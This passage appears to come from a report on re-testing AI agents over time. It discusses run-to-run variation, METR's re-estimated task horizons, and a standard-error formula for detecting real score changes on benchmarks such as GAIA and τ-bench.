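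*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) includes an even smaller example. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the provider's systems. Chance could explain the different results equally well, because a model that fails such a test 10% of the time will pass one day and fail the next 9% of the time.

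METR (2026) came closest to re-testing a whole set of agents, though for a different purpose. When it moved to new tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is mildly reassuring. However, the tasks and software changed along with the date, and some of the other 19 models could not be re-tested because they were no longer publicly available.

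Outcome consistency can help with the design of a proper re-test, because it determines how large a change must be to stand out from run-to-run variation. If a tester runs the same T tasks K times each and finds an outcome consistency of C, the standard error of the success rate on those tasks is

√[(1 − C) / (4 × (K − 1) × T)].

For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, C is 0.60, K is 5 and T is 165, so the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two dates is √2 times as large, so a change of more than about 3.4 points would be significant at the 5% level. With only 26 tasks and the same consistency, the change would have to exceed 8.6 points.

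The cause of a significant change could still be unclear. Many GAIA tasks require the live web, so a later score could fall because a website has moved or removed a page. τ-bench avoids this by simulating the airline's database, but a tester would also have to keep its simulated customers unchanged.
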